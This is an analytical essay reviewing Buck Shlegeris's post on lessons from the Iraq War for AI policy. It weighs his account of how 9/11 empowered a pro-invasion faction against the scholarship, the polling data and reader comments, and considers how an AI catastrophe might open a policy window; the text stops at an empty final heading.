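# Buck Shlegeris's "Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy"

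## The post and its account of the road to war

*Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* is a short essay by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris on how governments might react to a disaster involving artificial intelligence. He published it on 10 July 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Shlegeris draws an analogy with the United States' invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had no part in the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11), but he thinks the United States invaded largely because the attacks had strengthened people in government who already wanted an invasion. He argues that a shocking event involving AI might strengthen some group in the same way, and that the resulting policy might have as little to do with the event.

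Redwood Research lists Shlegeris as its chief executive. He has worked there since mid-2021 and previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. On its home page, Redwood describes itself as a nonprofit that studies the risks of powerful AI systems purposefully acting against their developers and human institutions. Its researchers introduced "AI control", a set of methods for monitoring AI agents that may be trying to do harm.

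Shlegeris admits at the start of the post that he is not a historian. He had read a bit about the war, talked to AIs about it, and talked to one national security professional, who agreed with the analysis and suggested some of its ideas. That agreement is some support for the analysis, but not an independent check on it, because the professional had contributed ideas. Shlegeris already had an interest in the subject, and in January 2025 had posted about articles he enjoyed in *International Security*, an academic journal on war and strategy. The history in the post is an amateur's sketch, but most of it is accurate and the errors are mostly small.

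### The history as Shlegeris tells it

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove its army out in early 1991. The ceasefire required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and to let United Nations inspectors verify that it had done so. The demand was reasonable because Iraq had developed biological and chemical weapons, and had used chemical ones against Iran in the 1980s and against civilians and rebels at home. According to Shlegeris, Iraq then broke the terms in several ways, including by no longer admitting inspectors, so the United States kept up sanctions and occasionally bombed it.

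This summary compresses a decade into a sentence or two. Inspectors worked in Iraq, despite much obstruction, until December 1998, when they left just before four days of American and British bombing. Iraq then kept them out for almost four years. The sanctions came from the UN, not from the United States alone.

Shlegeris suggests two reasons why Iraq's government refused inspection even though it had no weapons to hide. It wanted "strategic ambiguity", keeping its regional enemies unsure of what it had so that they would hesitate to attack. Its leaders also saw the inspections as violations of sovereignty, which made rejecting them both desirable and good politics.

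The first reason has solid support. The US defence secretary and the director of central intelligence set up the Iraq Survey Group after the invasion, and according to the CIA it investigated Iraq's weapons programmes from May 2003 to September 2004. The group concluded that Iraq's WMD capability was essentially destroyed in 1991 and that Saddam Hussein, the country's dictator, wanted to recreate it once sanctions ended. It found that his main motive was Iran, followed by balancing Israel and gaining standing in the Arab world. According to PBS (2004), the group's head, Charles Duelfer, also reported that Saddam wanted the world to think he had more weapons than he did. Shlegeris is therefore right that Iraq was not producing WMD, but he leaves out that Saddam hoped to do so again.

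Meanwhile, the Project for the New American Century (PNAC), a Washington think tank founded in 1997, called for Saddam's removal. Shlegeris puts it at the centre of a faction of the Republican establishment whose members feared that Iraq would use WMD against America or its allies. He adds that they perhaps also thought nation-building was good for American security. He dates their campaign for regime change from 1997, but PNAC's open letter urging President Bill Clinton to remove Saddam came in January 1998.

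He makes a bigger slip about nation-building when he writes that its record looked somewhat better at the time because the recent American experiences of it were Germany and Japan. Those occupations began in 1945. The United States had since attempted nation-building in Somalia, Haiti and the Balkans, and Somalia had gone badly enough that American politicians were still arguing about it.

George W. Bush was one of those politicians. In his campaign for the presidency he criticised Clinton's foreign interventions, said he opposed nation-building, and promised a "humble" foreign policy, with most of the emphasis on matters at home. (The post has him running in 1999. He entered the race that year, but the election was in November 2000.)

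Bush took office in January 2001 with a staff divided over foreign policy, which Shlegeris sorts into four groups. Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld belonged to the Project for the New American Century (PNAC) or "neoconservative" faction, which wanted to use American hegemony to promote democracy and topple regimes it disliked. Neoconservatives were a loose American movement that favoured using US power, alone if necessary, to maintain US primacy and spread democracy, though historians disagree about how well the label fits either man. Secretary of State Colin Powell and his department were cautious and opposed acting alone where that might upset allies. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, was a scholar of the Soviet Union who focused mostly on competition with Russia and China. Many other senior staff focused on domestic issues.

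No group was dominant, and Bush was not paying much attention to foreign policy. Shlegeris writes of this period, "There's no way they would have invaded Iraq." This is the boldest claim in his history and the one his argument most depends on, because if the administration would have invaded anyway, 9/11 changed only the date. He supports it with the range of opinion among the staff and Bush's lack of interest, which make the claim plausible but far less certain than "no way" suggests.

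Then, on 9/11, al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. Shlegeris calls it probably the biggest shock since the Second World War, and says it left Bush and the country scared and vengeful. It also seemed plausible that more attacks of that size were coming. In the comments on the LessWrong version of the post, a reader for whom the war was a formative political experience added two events that the post omits, the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 and the sniper shootings around Washington a year later, which made 9/11 look like part of a trend. The anthrax letters showed that attacks could be technologically sophisticated, and the shootings showed that they could hit anyone anywhere.

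Shlegeris argues that Cheney was reacting less to 9/11 than to the prospect of a far deadlier attack. He describes Cheney as inclined to worry about novel, extreme threats, and mentions his part in continuity-of-government exercises, in which officials rehearse keeping the state running after a catastrophe. War games about a smallpox attack on an American city particularly concerned Cheney. Shlegeris puts the simulated deaths in the millions, which is a little high for Dark Winter, the best known of these games, held in June 2001. Its organisers' worst case was about three million infections and one million deaths, which is still far more deaths than on 9/11.

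Bush kept asking whether Iraq was connected to 9/11, which it was not. But Iraq did look vaguely like a threat, and the people who had long wanted to invade now had an easier case to make, because a state that sponsored terrorism and was known for making WMD seemed much more frightening than it had in August 2001. Shlegeris skips the earlier war in Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had its bases. The United States attacked there in October 2001, so it had already made the obvious, direct response to 9/11 before it invaded Iraq.

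Many people in the administration, and then many in the public, believed that Iraq had WMD. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could build a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. They were also wrong in judging that it had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making more, and that it probably had a chemical stockpile of up to 500 metric tons.

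Shlegeris gives several explanations for the mistake. Officials suffered from confirmation bias and were under political pressure to advocate the invasion. People outside the administration then deferred to it too much, and they couldn't easily check its claims because a substantial part of its evidence was classified. He says the intelligence agencies may also have been overcorrecting for earlier failures. Before the 1991 war they had underestimated how close Iraq was to a nuclear weapon, and they had just failed to act on the warnings before 9/11.

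When a LessWrong reader objected that the worry about WMD had been legitimate, Shlegeris agreed that it was reasonable to think Iraq had such weapons, given what people knew beforehand. PBS reported that even Duelfer, a former UN inspector, had expected to find more than his team did. Shlegeris faulted the administration for claiming to have much stronger evidence than it had, which he attributed partly to groupthink and partly to the wish to persuade. This account is better than the one in the post because it distinguishes being wrong about the weapons from overstating the evidence for them.

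Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002, and in November the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq readmit the inspectors. With an invasion looming, Iraq let them in. They found no sign of the programmes that American officials had described, but the invasion began anyway, on 20 March 2003. The post doesn't explain why the inspections failed to stop it. According to the LessWrong commenter who brought up the anthrax letters, by the time the inspectors had found nothing, the administration already had its vote in Congress and a UN resolution ambiguous enough for it to claim authority for war, and there was a lot of momentum.

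In October 2004 Duelfer told a Senate committee that Iraq had given up its WMD in 1991 and had no stockpiles, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004). The American and British governments had given the threat of those weapons as their main reason for invading. Shlegeris ends his history with the occupation, where he says the Americans quickly made "egregious errors", such as dismissing most of Iraq's soldiers and officials. He thinks the attempt to build a new state might have worked without such mistakes. He is right about the army, which the occupation authority dissolved in May 2003, but he overstates the dismissal of officials. The authority carried out a sweeping purge of senior members of Saddam's Baath Party from public jobs, but most civil servants stayed in place.

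### What he takes from it

Shlegeris draws four lessons that he finds surprisingly relevant to AI:

1. A shocking event made one faction dominant where several had been competing, because the event roughly fitted that faction's view that America should use its hegemony and that rogue states were a threat.
2. Elites drove the response more than the public did, and Americans were not calling for an invasion of Iraq until the administration began to advocate one.
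3. Officials generalised from the attack they had suffered to other attacks they might suffer, and they showed some scope sensitivity, which means responding more strongly to a threat the more people it could harm.
4. The administration carried out its response incompetently and with awful consequences, and the failure hurt the war's supporters and helped its opponents.

He then turns to AI in two bullet points, which use four terms. A non-existential AI catastrophe is a disaster involving AI, perhaps on the scale of 9/11, that doesn't threaten humanity's survival. A policy window is a period, often after a shock, in which governments can adopt measures that were politically impossible before. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI. An AI takeover is AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes.

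The first possibility is that a non-existential AI catastrophe opens a policy window for responses that seem extreme and do not simply address the harm done. The second is that the factions the catastrophe empowers choose bad policies or carry out their policies terribly.

His example for the first is an extreme case of people misusing AI, which ends up empowering those who mostly worry about an intelligence explosion and AI takeover. That group, which may then bungle its chance, is more or less his own side, though Shlegeris does not remark on it. Redwood exists to study AI systems that act against their developers. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which he and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt released in January 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%. Shlegeris said there that takeover was not by far the largest source of his uncertainty about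 the future, and that he also worried about power becoming concentrated in human hands.

The post does not estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, or how likely one would be to play out as 9/11 did. Shlegeris also does not survey other crises to see how often a shock strengthens a faction in this way. He mentions covid and the Spanish flu in one line, as disasters that did not prompt the scope sensitivity seen in 2001. He does not recommend any policy.

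Some readers still drew a recommendation from the post. Shlegeris did not write that AI governance should "anticipate and guard against opportunistic or overbroad responses", but he implied it, according to an automated summary posted under the EA Forum version. His gloomy story about Iraq could suggest that reading. The summary is also unreliable on the third lesson, describing "scope-insensitive overreactions" where Shlegeris had found some scope sensitivity. A human commenter there, Davidmanheim, thought the key takeaway should be almost the opposite of caution, and that people should be paying for clear plans now so that good ones exist when there is an opening to change policy.

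## How a shock can put one faction in charge

Shlegeris's first lesson carries most of the weight of his comparison. A faction here is a group inside a government or party that shares a policy aim and competes with other groups for influence. In steps, Shlegeris's argument runs:

1. Several factions compete, and none is dominant.
2. A shock roughly fits one faction's outlook.
3. That faction gains power over the others.
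4. It enacts what it already wanted.

The fit in step 2 can be very loose. Shlegeris writes only that 9/11 roughly supported the faction's "basic vibe". DylanRMatthews, commenting on the EA Forum version of the post, thought this explained something even big histories of the war had missed. Sceptics couldn't believe that the United States would respond to an al-Qaeda attack by going after Iraq. They were looking for a logical link between the two, when they should have asked which factions in government the attack had strengthened.

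### Why now, and why Iraq

Scholars have argued over the causes of the Iraq War for twenty years. In his 2023 review of their work, *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, Joseph Stieb sorts most of these scholars into two schools.

Members of the security school, including Melvyn Leffler and Robert Jervis, think the Bush administration invaded Iraq mainly to protect the United States. After 9/11, officials were frightened and angry, and would no longer accept risks they had tolerated before. Iraq seemed to pose more of those risks than any other state, because it was hostile, threatened its neighbours, had sought WMD and had links to terrorists.

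The hegemony school includes Ahsan Butt and Stephen Walt, who think the war's main aim was to preserve and extend American dominance, and that Iraq's weapons were more a pretext than a motive. Butt argues that 9/11 had damaged America's reputation for being unassailable, and that crushing another country would restore it. Iraq was a suitable target because it was weak, isolated and unpopular with Americans. Walt puts more emphasis on the desire to spread liberal democracy, which American leaders considered good in itself and useful for keeping America dominant.

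The schools differ partly over how much to trust officials' own accounts. Leffler interviewed most of the leading officials, who have an obvious interest in saying that they acted from fear and a sense of duty. In *Confronting the Iraq War* (2023), a review of Leffler's book, Stieb argues that Leffler trusted them too much and paid too little attention to their writings from the 1990s. Stieb thinks more scholars probably favor the hegemony school.

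Fear of WMD and terrorism doesn't by itself explain why the administration chose Iraq, since North Korea had more advanced WMD programmes and Iran sponsored terrorism more actively. The pursuit of dominance was a constant of American policy, so it doesn't explain why the war came in 2003 rather than, for example, in 1998, when the inspectors left. Stieb describes one proposal for combining the two schools, which uses the security school to explain the timing and the hegemony school to explain the choice of Iraq.

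This is close to Shlegeris's argument that the shock determines when a government acts and an older preference determines the target. Stieb also writes that few analysts dispute that an American invasion and occupation of Iraq would have been almost inconceivable without 9/11. Shlegeris's claim that there was "no way" the administration would have invaded otherwise looked overconfident based on his own evidence, but most of the field supports it.

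Stieb doubts that the two schools can fully agree, because it is hard to describe the same officials as both set on removing Saddam and open to other ways of disarming him. Leffler thinks Bush made up his mind in January 2003. Michael Mazarr, who interviewed many of the participants for his book, thinks the administration was committed to Saddam's downfall by the end of 2001. Both dates come after 9/11, so the disagreement matters less to the faction argument than it might seem.

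### Whose idea it was

The factions disagreed about Iraq before the attacks. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Powell promoted "smart sanctions" during 2001 to encourage Iraq to disarm, but 9/11 effectively ended that policy. In a talk at the Hoover Institution (2023), Leffler said that Powell, Rumsfeld, Cheney and Rice discussed proposals for dealing with Iraq that July and August, but they could not agree on any of them and none reached the president.

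But the factions agreed on the goal. In 1998 Congress had passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made regime change in Iraq official American policy, and Leffler finds that senior officials under Clinton and Bush had identical attitudes to Saddam. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that Powell knew three days into the Bush administration that regime change would be a principal focus. Stieb calls this shared view the "regime change consensus". The factions competed over how to remove Saddam and how much to risk in doing it, which is a narrower contest than the one Shlegeris describes.

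Scholars also dispute who belonged to the neoconservative faction and how much influence it had. Shlegeris includes Cheney and Rumsfeld, but Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay class Bush and most of his top advisers as "assertive nationalists", hard-line conservatives who would use force against threats but were generally reluctant to remake the world in America's image. Leffler says that Bush made the key decisions on Iraq himself, and that neoconservatives such as Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, certainly did not. Frank Harvey goes furthest, arguing that the neoconservatives were extraneous and lost most of the debates on Iraq before the invasion.

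Cheney's record supports the doubters. He was defense secretary in 1991, when the United States left Saddam in power, and The Irish Times quotes him defending that choice in 1996. He said removing Saddam would have tied down a very large force for a long time, and "then you've got to worry about what comes after". Tunc (2005), in *What Was It All About After All?*, finds that Cheney and Rice championed military action only after 9/11, but counts Rumsfeld among the long-standing hawks. Shlegeris's grouping still has some basis, because both Cheney and Rumsfeld signed PNAC's founding statement in 1997.

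On the other side, Andrew Flibbert thinks the war can't be explained without the neoconservatives, because the United States needed some reason to attack a country that had not attacked it. He argues that Wolfowitz, Douglas Feith at the Pentagon and Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis "Scooter" Libby, linked Iraq to terrorism by fitting 9/11 into a larger set of ideas about America's role in the world. They pressed those ideas while Rice and Powell seemed sceptical of focusing on Iraq. Justin Vaïsse adds that Bush and Rice essentially adopted a neoconservative outlook after the attacks.

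Flibbert and the doubters disagree less than they seem to. The neoconservatives mostly held second-rank posts and did not make the decision, but they had arguments ready for the people who did. Hardly anyone changed jobs after the attacks, and Bush, Cheney, Rumsfeld, Powell and Rice all held the same offices in March 2003 as on 9/11. The faction gained influence more because officials came to share its view than because its members were promoted.

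The conversion also took time. Wolfowitz argued for removing Saddam at Camp David, the president's country retreat, on the weekend after 9/11, and lost. George Tenet, the CIA director, recorded in his memoir a vote of four to zero against including Iraq in the immediate response, with Rumsfeld abstaining (quoted in Salon, 2007). In History News Network's *Why We Went to War on Iraq*, Leffler writes that Bush put Afghanistan first and that Cheney agreed. Attention shifted to Iraq over the following winter, after the Taliban had fallen with surprising ease. Leffler told his Hoover Institution audience that the United States would not have invaded Iraq without that apparent success. If so, the hawks needed an easy victory as well as the shock.

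After 9/11, the faction backed a much bigger war than it had previously wanted. A review of Robert Draper's book *To Start a War* in The New York Review of Books notes that Wolfowitz, Libby and a few other neoconservatives had never pushed for an invasion before. They had imagined small bands of Iraqi dissidents beating Saddam's army with the help of American air strikes.

Step 2 therefore holds up well, but the other steps need changes. In the version that the evidence supports, officials share an aim but disagree about how far to go to achieve it. A shock then fits the arguments of those who would go furthest, leaders outside that group adopt those arguments, and the government ends up going further than the group had proposed.

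### From hijacked aircraft to germs

Shlegeris's third lesson was that officials generalised from 9/11 to other kinds of attack, and gave some weight to how many people those attacks could kill. The hijackers had used airliners, but the administration was most afraid of chemical and biological weapons, which might kill far more people.

He is right about the fear, which had a basis. The anthrax letters closed a Senate office building and forced the Supreme Court to meet elsewhere. When American forces took over al-Qaeda's training camps in Afghanistan, they found what Leffler calls incontrovertible evidence that the group was seeking chemical and biological weapons. Every day Bush received a "threat matrix", a list of all the threats that had reached the intelligence agencies in the previous day or two. Leffler says everyone now agrees that this was a terrible idea, because it made the country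 seem under even greater threat than it was.

The officials were much worse at judging how likely these attacks were. A Council on Foreign Relations essay names Cheney as the main proponent of the view that a nuclear, chemical or biological attack by terrorists was unacceptable. An official who will not tolerate any risk of an attack has no reason to estimate its probability. Stieb quotes a memo from the week after 9/11 in which Wolfowitz wrote that even a 10% chance of Saddam's involvement would make eliminating the threat from him "a maximum priority". The CIA set up a "Red Cell" to invent frightening scenarios, and one member told Draper that its goal was "plausibility, not anybody's notion of truth". The Red Cell never considered that Saddam might have no WMD. Draper told CBS News that the war came from "an overreliance on the imagination".

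Some officials may have wanted to attack Iraq before they feared WMD. Tenet could not recall anyone mentioning WMD when Wolfowitz made his case at Camp David. Wolfowitz later described the weapons as the one issue everyone could agree on.

Shlegeris says this kind of generalisation was "completely absent" after covid and the 1918 flu, meaning that governments did not become terrified of worse pandemics. "Completely" is too strong, since World Health Organization members adopted an agreement on future pandemics in May 2025, two months before he posted. But nothing after covid resembled the alarm of 2001. Someone he spoke to thought this was because people react very differently to disease than to other threats. That can't be the whole explanation, because smallpox was one of the things that scared Cheney. He presumably saw it differently from covid because an enemy would be spreading it on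 purpose.

### Ideas lying around

The LessWrong commenters were more interested in how an idea gets adopted after a shock. One called the war one of the best recent examples of policy change outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people in politics consider respectable. This commenter seems to have written *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a LessWrong post from March 2025. The post takes its theory from the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around".

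The post's explanation is that American government has many points where someone can block a proposal, so officials assume most proposals will fail and avoid spending time on them. They may privately agree with a radical idea but still wait for an opening, and a crisis gives them all that opening at once.

The comment on Iraq adds that the people who work on an issue maintain the Overton window by treating anyone who strays outside it as unserious. When an event surprises them, they stop doing this, and the window temporarily disappears rather than shifting slightly towards the radicals. Anyone with an idea ready can then get a hearing.

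The model's examples show that a response can go far beyond the problem that prompted it. Three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, Congress passed a rescue programme about ten times larger than Lehman would have needed. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress responded in 1962 partly by requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked, although the complaints about thalidomide concerned its safety, not its effectiveness.

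Shlegeris accepts Friedman's view at "about 90% strength" and doubts only that real change requires a crisis. A reader of the post offered the second Trump administration as a counterexample to that requirement, because it has adopted many policies from outside the Overton window without a crisis to prompt them. This is a good objection, but it doesn't affect Friedman's claim about what happens when a crisis does come.

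Another reader pointed out that political scientists have long studied such shocks as "focusing events", a term that John Kingdon introduced and Thomas Birkland developed. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of officials and the public to a problem. In Kingdon's theory, policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics come together, so having a solution ready is not enough. Birkland studied disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills, and found that many drew attention to a problem without leading to much new policy. His findings are a useful corrective to Friedman's model, which its supporters tend to illustrate with crises that did lead to change.

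In reply to the comment on Iraq, a reader asked why the United States had not gone after Saudi Arabia, where 15 of the 19 hijackers came from. The reader's answer was that nobody had a plan ready for invading it, because a war there would have cut off oil that the American economy depended on. Constraints like that exist before a crisis and persist through it, and they affect which ideas are available when the crisis comes.

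Other readers tried to explain why one available idea wins over the others. One suggested that PNAC's position gained influence because it followed from the attacks in "one logical step", and that a different position could have won if it had followed as directly. Flibbert's work suggests, however, that Wolfowitz and his allies had to persuade people that this step made sense. Another commenter thought that policymakers consider only a few options in a crisis, perhaps three, so it helps to be someone they already know to call. Wolfowitz was already at Camp David with them that weekend.

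### Other explanations for the war

Some readers thought the cause Shlegeris identified was wrong, or at least not the main one. The most detailed reply focused on President Bush. On this account, 9/11 gave the White House great freedom of action, and Congress, the UN and the public might have restrained it but were disinclined to. Bush liked broad narratives and saw himself as a wartime leader. Afghanistan was too small a war for that role, and Saddam was the obvious next enemy, partly because a faction had spent years saying so.

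The commenter cited an article on the blog Scholar's Stage for the claim that the administration hardly discussed whether to invade. Tanner Greer, who writes the blog, makes the same claim in *Pausing at the Precipice* (2022). Drawing on Mazarr's research, he reports that the National Security Council never formally debated whether to go to war. Officials discussed how to prepare for an invasion and what its objectives should be, but not whether to invade. Mazarr thinks this was because removing Saddam had come to feel like a moral duty, and people doing their duty don't dwell on the consequences.

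Draper similarly concluded that there was "no 'process' of any kind" behind the decision. He describes a meeting on "Why Iraq Now" at which a CIA analyst wondered aloud why Saddam was a threat, and Libby turned to Feith and asked, "Who is this guy?" Pfiffner (2018), in *President Bush and the Invasion of Iraq*, however, lists former generals and members of Bush's father's administration among those with reservations. Powell also had deep misgivings but mostly kept them to himself.

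This explains better than Shlegeris's account why nobody stopped the war, and it fits the evidence that Bush made the decision. It still relies on the faction to explain why a president looking for another enemy settled on Iraq. It also makes the result depend more on who is president when the shock comes, since a different president with the same advisers might have let Wolfowitz's idea drop.

A commenter called CB objected that the post left out oil. CB quoted John Abizaid, a former head of US forces in the Middle East, who said in 2007, "Of course it's about oil; we can't really deny that." CB also mentioned the Bush family's ties to the oil industry and a former Treasury secretary's claim that plans to invade Iraq existed before 9/11.

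Most of the scholars here reject oil as a motive. Leffler found almost no evidence for it, and Tunc also dismisses it. According to Greer, when oil came up in war councils, it was because officials assumed that Iraq's revenues would pay for reconstruction. Stieb lists some scholars who emphasise oil, but calls the explanation controversial. Leffler says that no war planning took place before 9/11, though officials were certainly discussing regime change, and the Treasury secretary could easily have confused the two. Oil did matter indirectly, because it was much of the reason the United States cared about the Gulf, and it put Saudi Arabia off limits.

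The last objection was that Iraq was not unusual among the many wars the United States has fought since 1945, so the right explanation should cover them all instead of relying on special events like 9/11. Another reader replied that Iraq was unusual because it was entirely "proactive", meaning that it aimed to prevent a future problem, while the wars in Korea and the Gulf, and arguably Vietnam, responded to aggression. The objector cited the Bay of Pigs, Grenada and Panama as counterexamples and argued that Vietnam was proactive too.

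The objector has some scholarly support. A historian at a Council on Foreign Relations event said that every American war except the one in Afghanistan was a war of choice, and in War on the Rocks' *Duty Bound to Disaster*, Mazarr finds the same sense of duty overriding caution in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. "Entirely proactive" does seem too strong. But Grenada and Panama were short operations against tiny opponents, and at the Bay of Pigs the United States sent Cuban exiles to fight. Overthrowing Iraq's government and then occupying a country of about 25 million people was a far bigger undertaking. A general American readiness to use force makes some war likely in most decades, but that readiness existed throughout the 1990s, when two presidents who wanted Saddam gone chose not to invade.

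## Who wanted the war, and who paid for its failure

Shlegeris's second lesson is that elites drove the response to 9/11 more than the public did. This rests on a claim about what people asked their government to do, which is different from what they would accept if the government proposed it. Polls support that claim, but they also show that most Americans would have accepted a war to remove Saddam years before Bush proposed one.

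### What Americans would accept

Gallup's *Nine Key Questions About Public Opinion on Iraq* (2002) reports that Saddam had the worst rating of any public figure Gallup had ever tested, 1% positive and 96% negative in December 1998. In various polls over the decade after the 1991 war, between 52% and 74% of Americans favoured removing him by force. Both ends of that range come from 2001, when support for "sending American troops back to the Persian Gulf" to remove him rose from 52% in February to 74% in November. Gallup used the same wording both times, so most of the rise was probably due to 9/11.

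But support had been that high even before the September 11 attacks. In February 1999, 74% told Gallup they would support using force to remove Saddam (Smeltz 2023, *With 20-Year Hindsight, Public Opinion and the Iraq War*).

Pew Research Center's *Americans Favor Force in Iraq, Somalia, Sudan and ...* (2002) reports a survey from about two weeks before Bush's "axis of evil" speech, which grouped Iraq with Iran and North Korea. In the survey, 73% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam's rule, and 56% favoured it even if thousands of American troops might be killed or wounded.

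Bush's officials had already talked about using force against Iraq before then. *Public Opinion on the War with Iraq* (2005), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, collects the major polls. Among its pre-war questions that attached no conditions, support for using force against Iraq was highest in a Newsweek poll of October 2001, at 81%. But the pollsters began the question by telling people that the administration had talked about doing so "in the fight against terrorism". Some supporters may just have been backing a very popular president a month after the September 11 attacks.

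Support then fell while the administration was making its case. By late August 2002, when Cheney told a veterans' convention there was "no doubt" that Saddam had WMD, Newsweek's figure was down to 62%. Pew's question about casualties shows a similar drop. These are some of the main results:

| Date | Question | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | Send troops back to the Gulf to remove Saddam (Gallup) | 52% | 42% |
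| November 2001 | The same | 74% | 20% |
| January 2002 | Military action to end Saddam's rule (Pew) | 73% | 16% |
| January 2002 | The same, even with thousands of US casualties | 56% | 31% |
| January 2003 | Military action to end Saddam's rule (Pew) | 68% | 25% |
| January 2003 | The same, even with thousands of US casualties | 43% | 48% |
| January 2003 | Invade with US ground troops (Gallup) | 52% | 43% |
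| January 2003 | Attack alone, without UN support (Newsweek) | 31% | 65% |

The administration won back some support for an invasion. Moore (2003), in *Public Rallying Around Bush's Call for War*, reports that it rose from 52% to 63% in about two weeks, after Bush's 2003 State of the Union address and Powell's presentation to the UN Security Council. Even then, only 36% thought Iraq was an immediate threat, but most of those who saw it as a long-term threat still favoured invading.

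Many supporters attached conditions. In September 2002, 79% told Gallup they would favour an invasion if other countries took part, but only 38% would if the United States had to act alone. Pew Research Center's *Public Struggles with Possible War in Iraq* (2003) estimated that between a quarter and a third of the public supported war unconditionally and fewer than one in five opposed it unconditionally. Everyone else said their support depended on allies, casualties or what the weapons inspectors found.

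These conditions hardly constrained Bush. The United States invaded with Britain and a few other allies but without a new UN vote. In February, 57% of Gallup's respondents had said they would support an invasion only with such a vote or would oppose it even then. Smeltz reports that 71% supported the decision once the war had started. AEI's warning that hypothetical questions are not always reliable guides to opinion gave a reason to expect this. People who said they would oppose a war without the UN were answering while the choice was still open, but by late March American troops were already fighting.

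### What they asked for

Public demand for the war is harder to measure, because asking people about invading Iraq suggests the idea to them. The best evidence comes from questions that let people raise the subject themselves. In its *Early October 2002 Election Study* (2002), Pew Research Center asked registered voters which issue they most wanted local candidates to discuss. Only 4% said Iraq, while 55% named an economic issue.

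That question probably understates interest in Iraq, since people don't expect a local candidate to decide whether to go to war. In the same survey, 52% said a possible war often came up in their conversations. Americans were paying attention to a debate that the administration had started, but few were pressing for an invasion. In a Gallup (2002) poll later that month, 25% chose invading immediately over giving diplomacy more time or never invading.

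The public's false belief that Saddam had helped the 9/11 attackers also made war easier to sell. In Pew's October survey, 66% held this belief. A LessWrong commenter argued that the administration caused it by mentioning Iraq and 9/11 together so often that people connected them. But the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Polls, not Bush Administration, helped shape Americans’ bias against Saddam* describes a study of every public poll on the question by the political scientist Scott Althaus and his co-author Devon Largio. They found that the belief was most common in the days just after the attacks and declined from then on, so Bush inherited it.

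They also found that pollsters had exaggerated it. Pew had asked whether Saddam "helped the terrorists" or was not involved, which left no room for a vague suspicion. When pollsters let people name a culprit themselves just after 9/11, they mostly named Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader. In the one poll that offered a range of answers, about one in five thought Saddam was directly involved. The administration still benefited from the belief, and its hints about Iraq's links to al-Qaeda can't have helped correct it.

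"Elites" is also too broad a word for the people who drove the policy. *2002 Chicago Council Survey* (Bouton and Page, 2002) found that in June 2002 the public and a sample of foreign policy leaders both opposed invading Iraq without allies. The leaders who worked in Congress and the administration were more willing than the other leaders to see the United States act alone in a crisis.

The second lesson therefore holds in a narrower form. A small group in the government chose the war and its timing, and the public had not asked for it. But a majority had already favored removing Saddam for most of a decade. The group's campaign mainly stopped that majority from shrinking further and made people more willing to go ahead without allies. The share who told CBS that the United States should act without waiting for allies rose from 22% in February 2002 to 37% a year later.

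### The army, the party and the unused plans

Shlegeris mentions the occupation's mistakes only in parentheses, but the two he has in mind are concrete examples of the incompetence in his fourth lesson.

The Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led body that governed occupied Iraq, made both of them in its first weeks under Paul Bremer, a retired diplomat. Its Order Number 1, of 16 May 2003, removed the top four ranks of the Baath Party from public jobs and banned them from getting new ones. It also removed all full party members from the top three layers of management in ministries, universities and hospitals. Many Iraqis had joined the party to get ahead at work, so the purge removed experienced managers and thousands of teachers, many of whom had little to do with Saddam's crimes.

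A week later, Order Number 2 dissolved the armed forces, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. Several hundred thousand men with military training lost their jobs. The order promised most of them a final payment but excluded senior Baathists, and it presumed that every officer ranked colonel or above was one. The authority agreed to regular payments only after former soldiers protested. Some of the officers joined the insurgency.

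Bremer argued that no army was left to dissolve, because the soldiers had gone home during the invasion and looters had stripped their barracks. He added that recalling a force with mostly Sunni Arab commanders would have alienated the Shia and Kurds it had persecuted. These are reasonable arguments against recalling the whole army, but they don't justify leaving its members without an income. The decision was also badly made. In March Bush had approved a plan to keep much of the regular army and use it for reconstruction, and Powell later said nobody consulted him before Bremer reversed it.

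The State Department had anticipated some of this. In 2002 and 2003, its Future of Iraq project brought together more than 200 Iraqis, many of them exiled professionals, to write papers on subjects such as justice, public health and the armed forces. The participants warned that looting might follow Saddam's fall and that demobilised soldiers would need work. The National Security Archive later published the papers, which fill 13 volumes.

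But in January 2003 Bush put the Pentagon in charge of post-war Iraq, and Rumsfeld had the project's director, Thomas Warrick, removed from the reconstruction team. After that, the project's papers had little influence. They were uneven, and closer to a collection of advice than a plan an official could carry out, so the occupation might have gone badly even if the Pentagon had read them closely.

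In a comment on the EA Forum version of Shlegeris's post, LuisEUrtubey cited the State Department's project as a warning to people who want plans ready for an AI disaster. It is a good example, because the project lost its influence when the department lost control of the occupation. Public opinion was not the obstacle, since 60% of respondents in an October 2002 Pew poll said they would favour a major effort to rebuild Iraq and establish a stable government there.

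The fighting lasted eight years. It killed more than 4,000 American troops and hundreds of thousands of Iraqis, according to Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs Bolstered U.S. Public ...* (2023).

### Why Bush won in 2004

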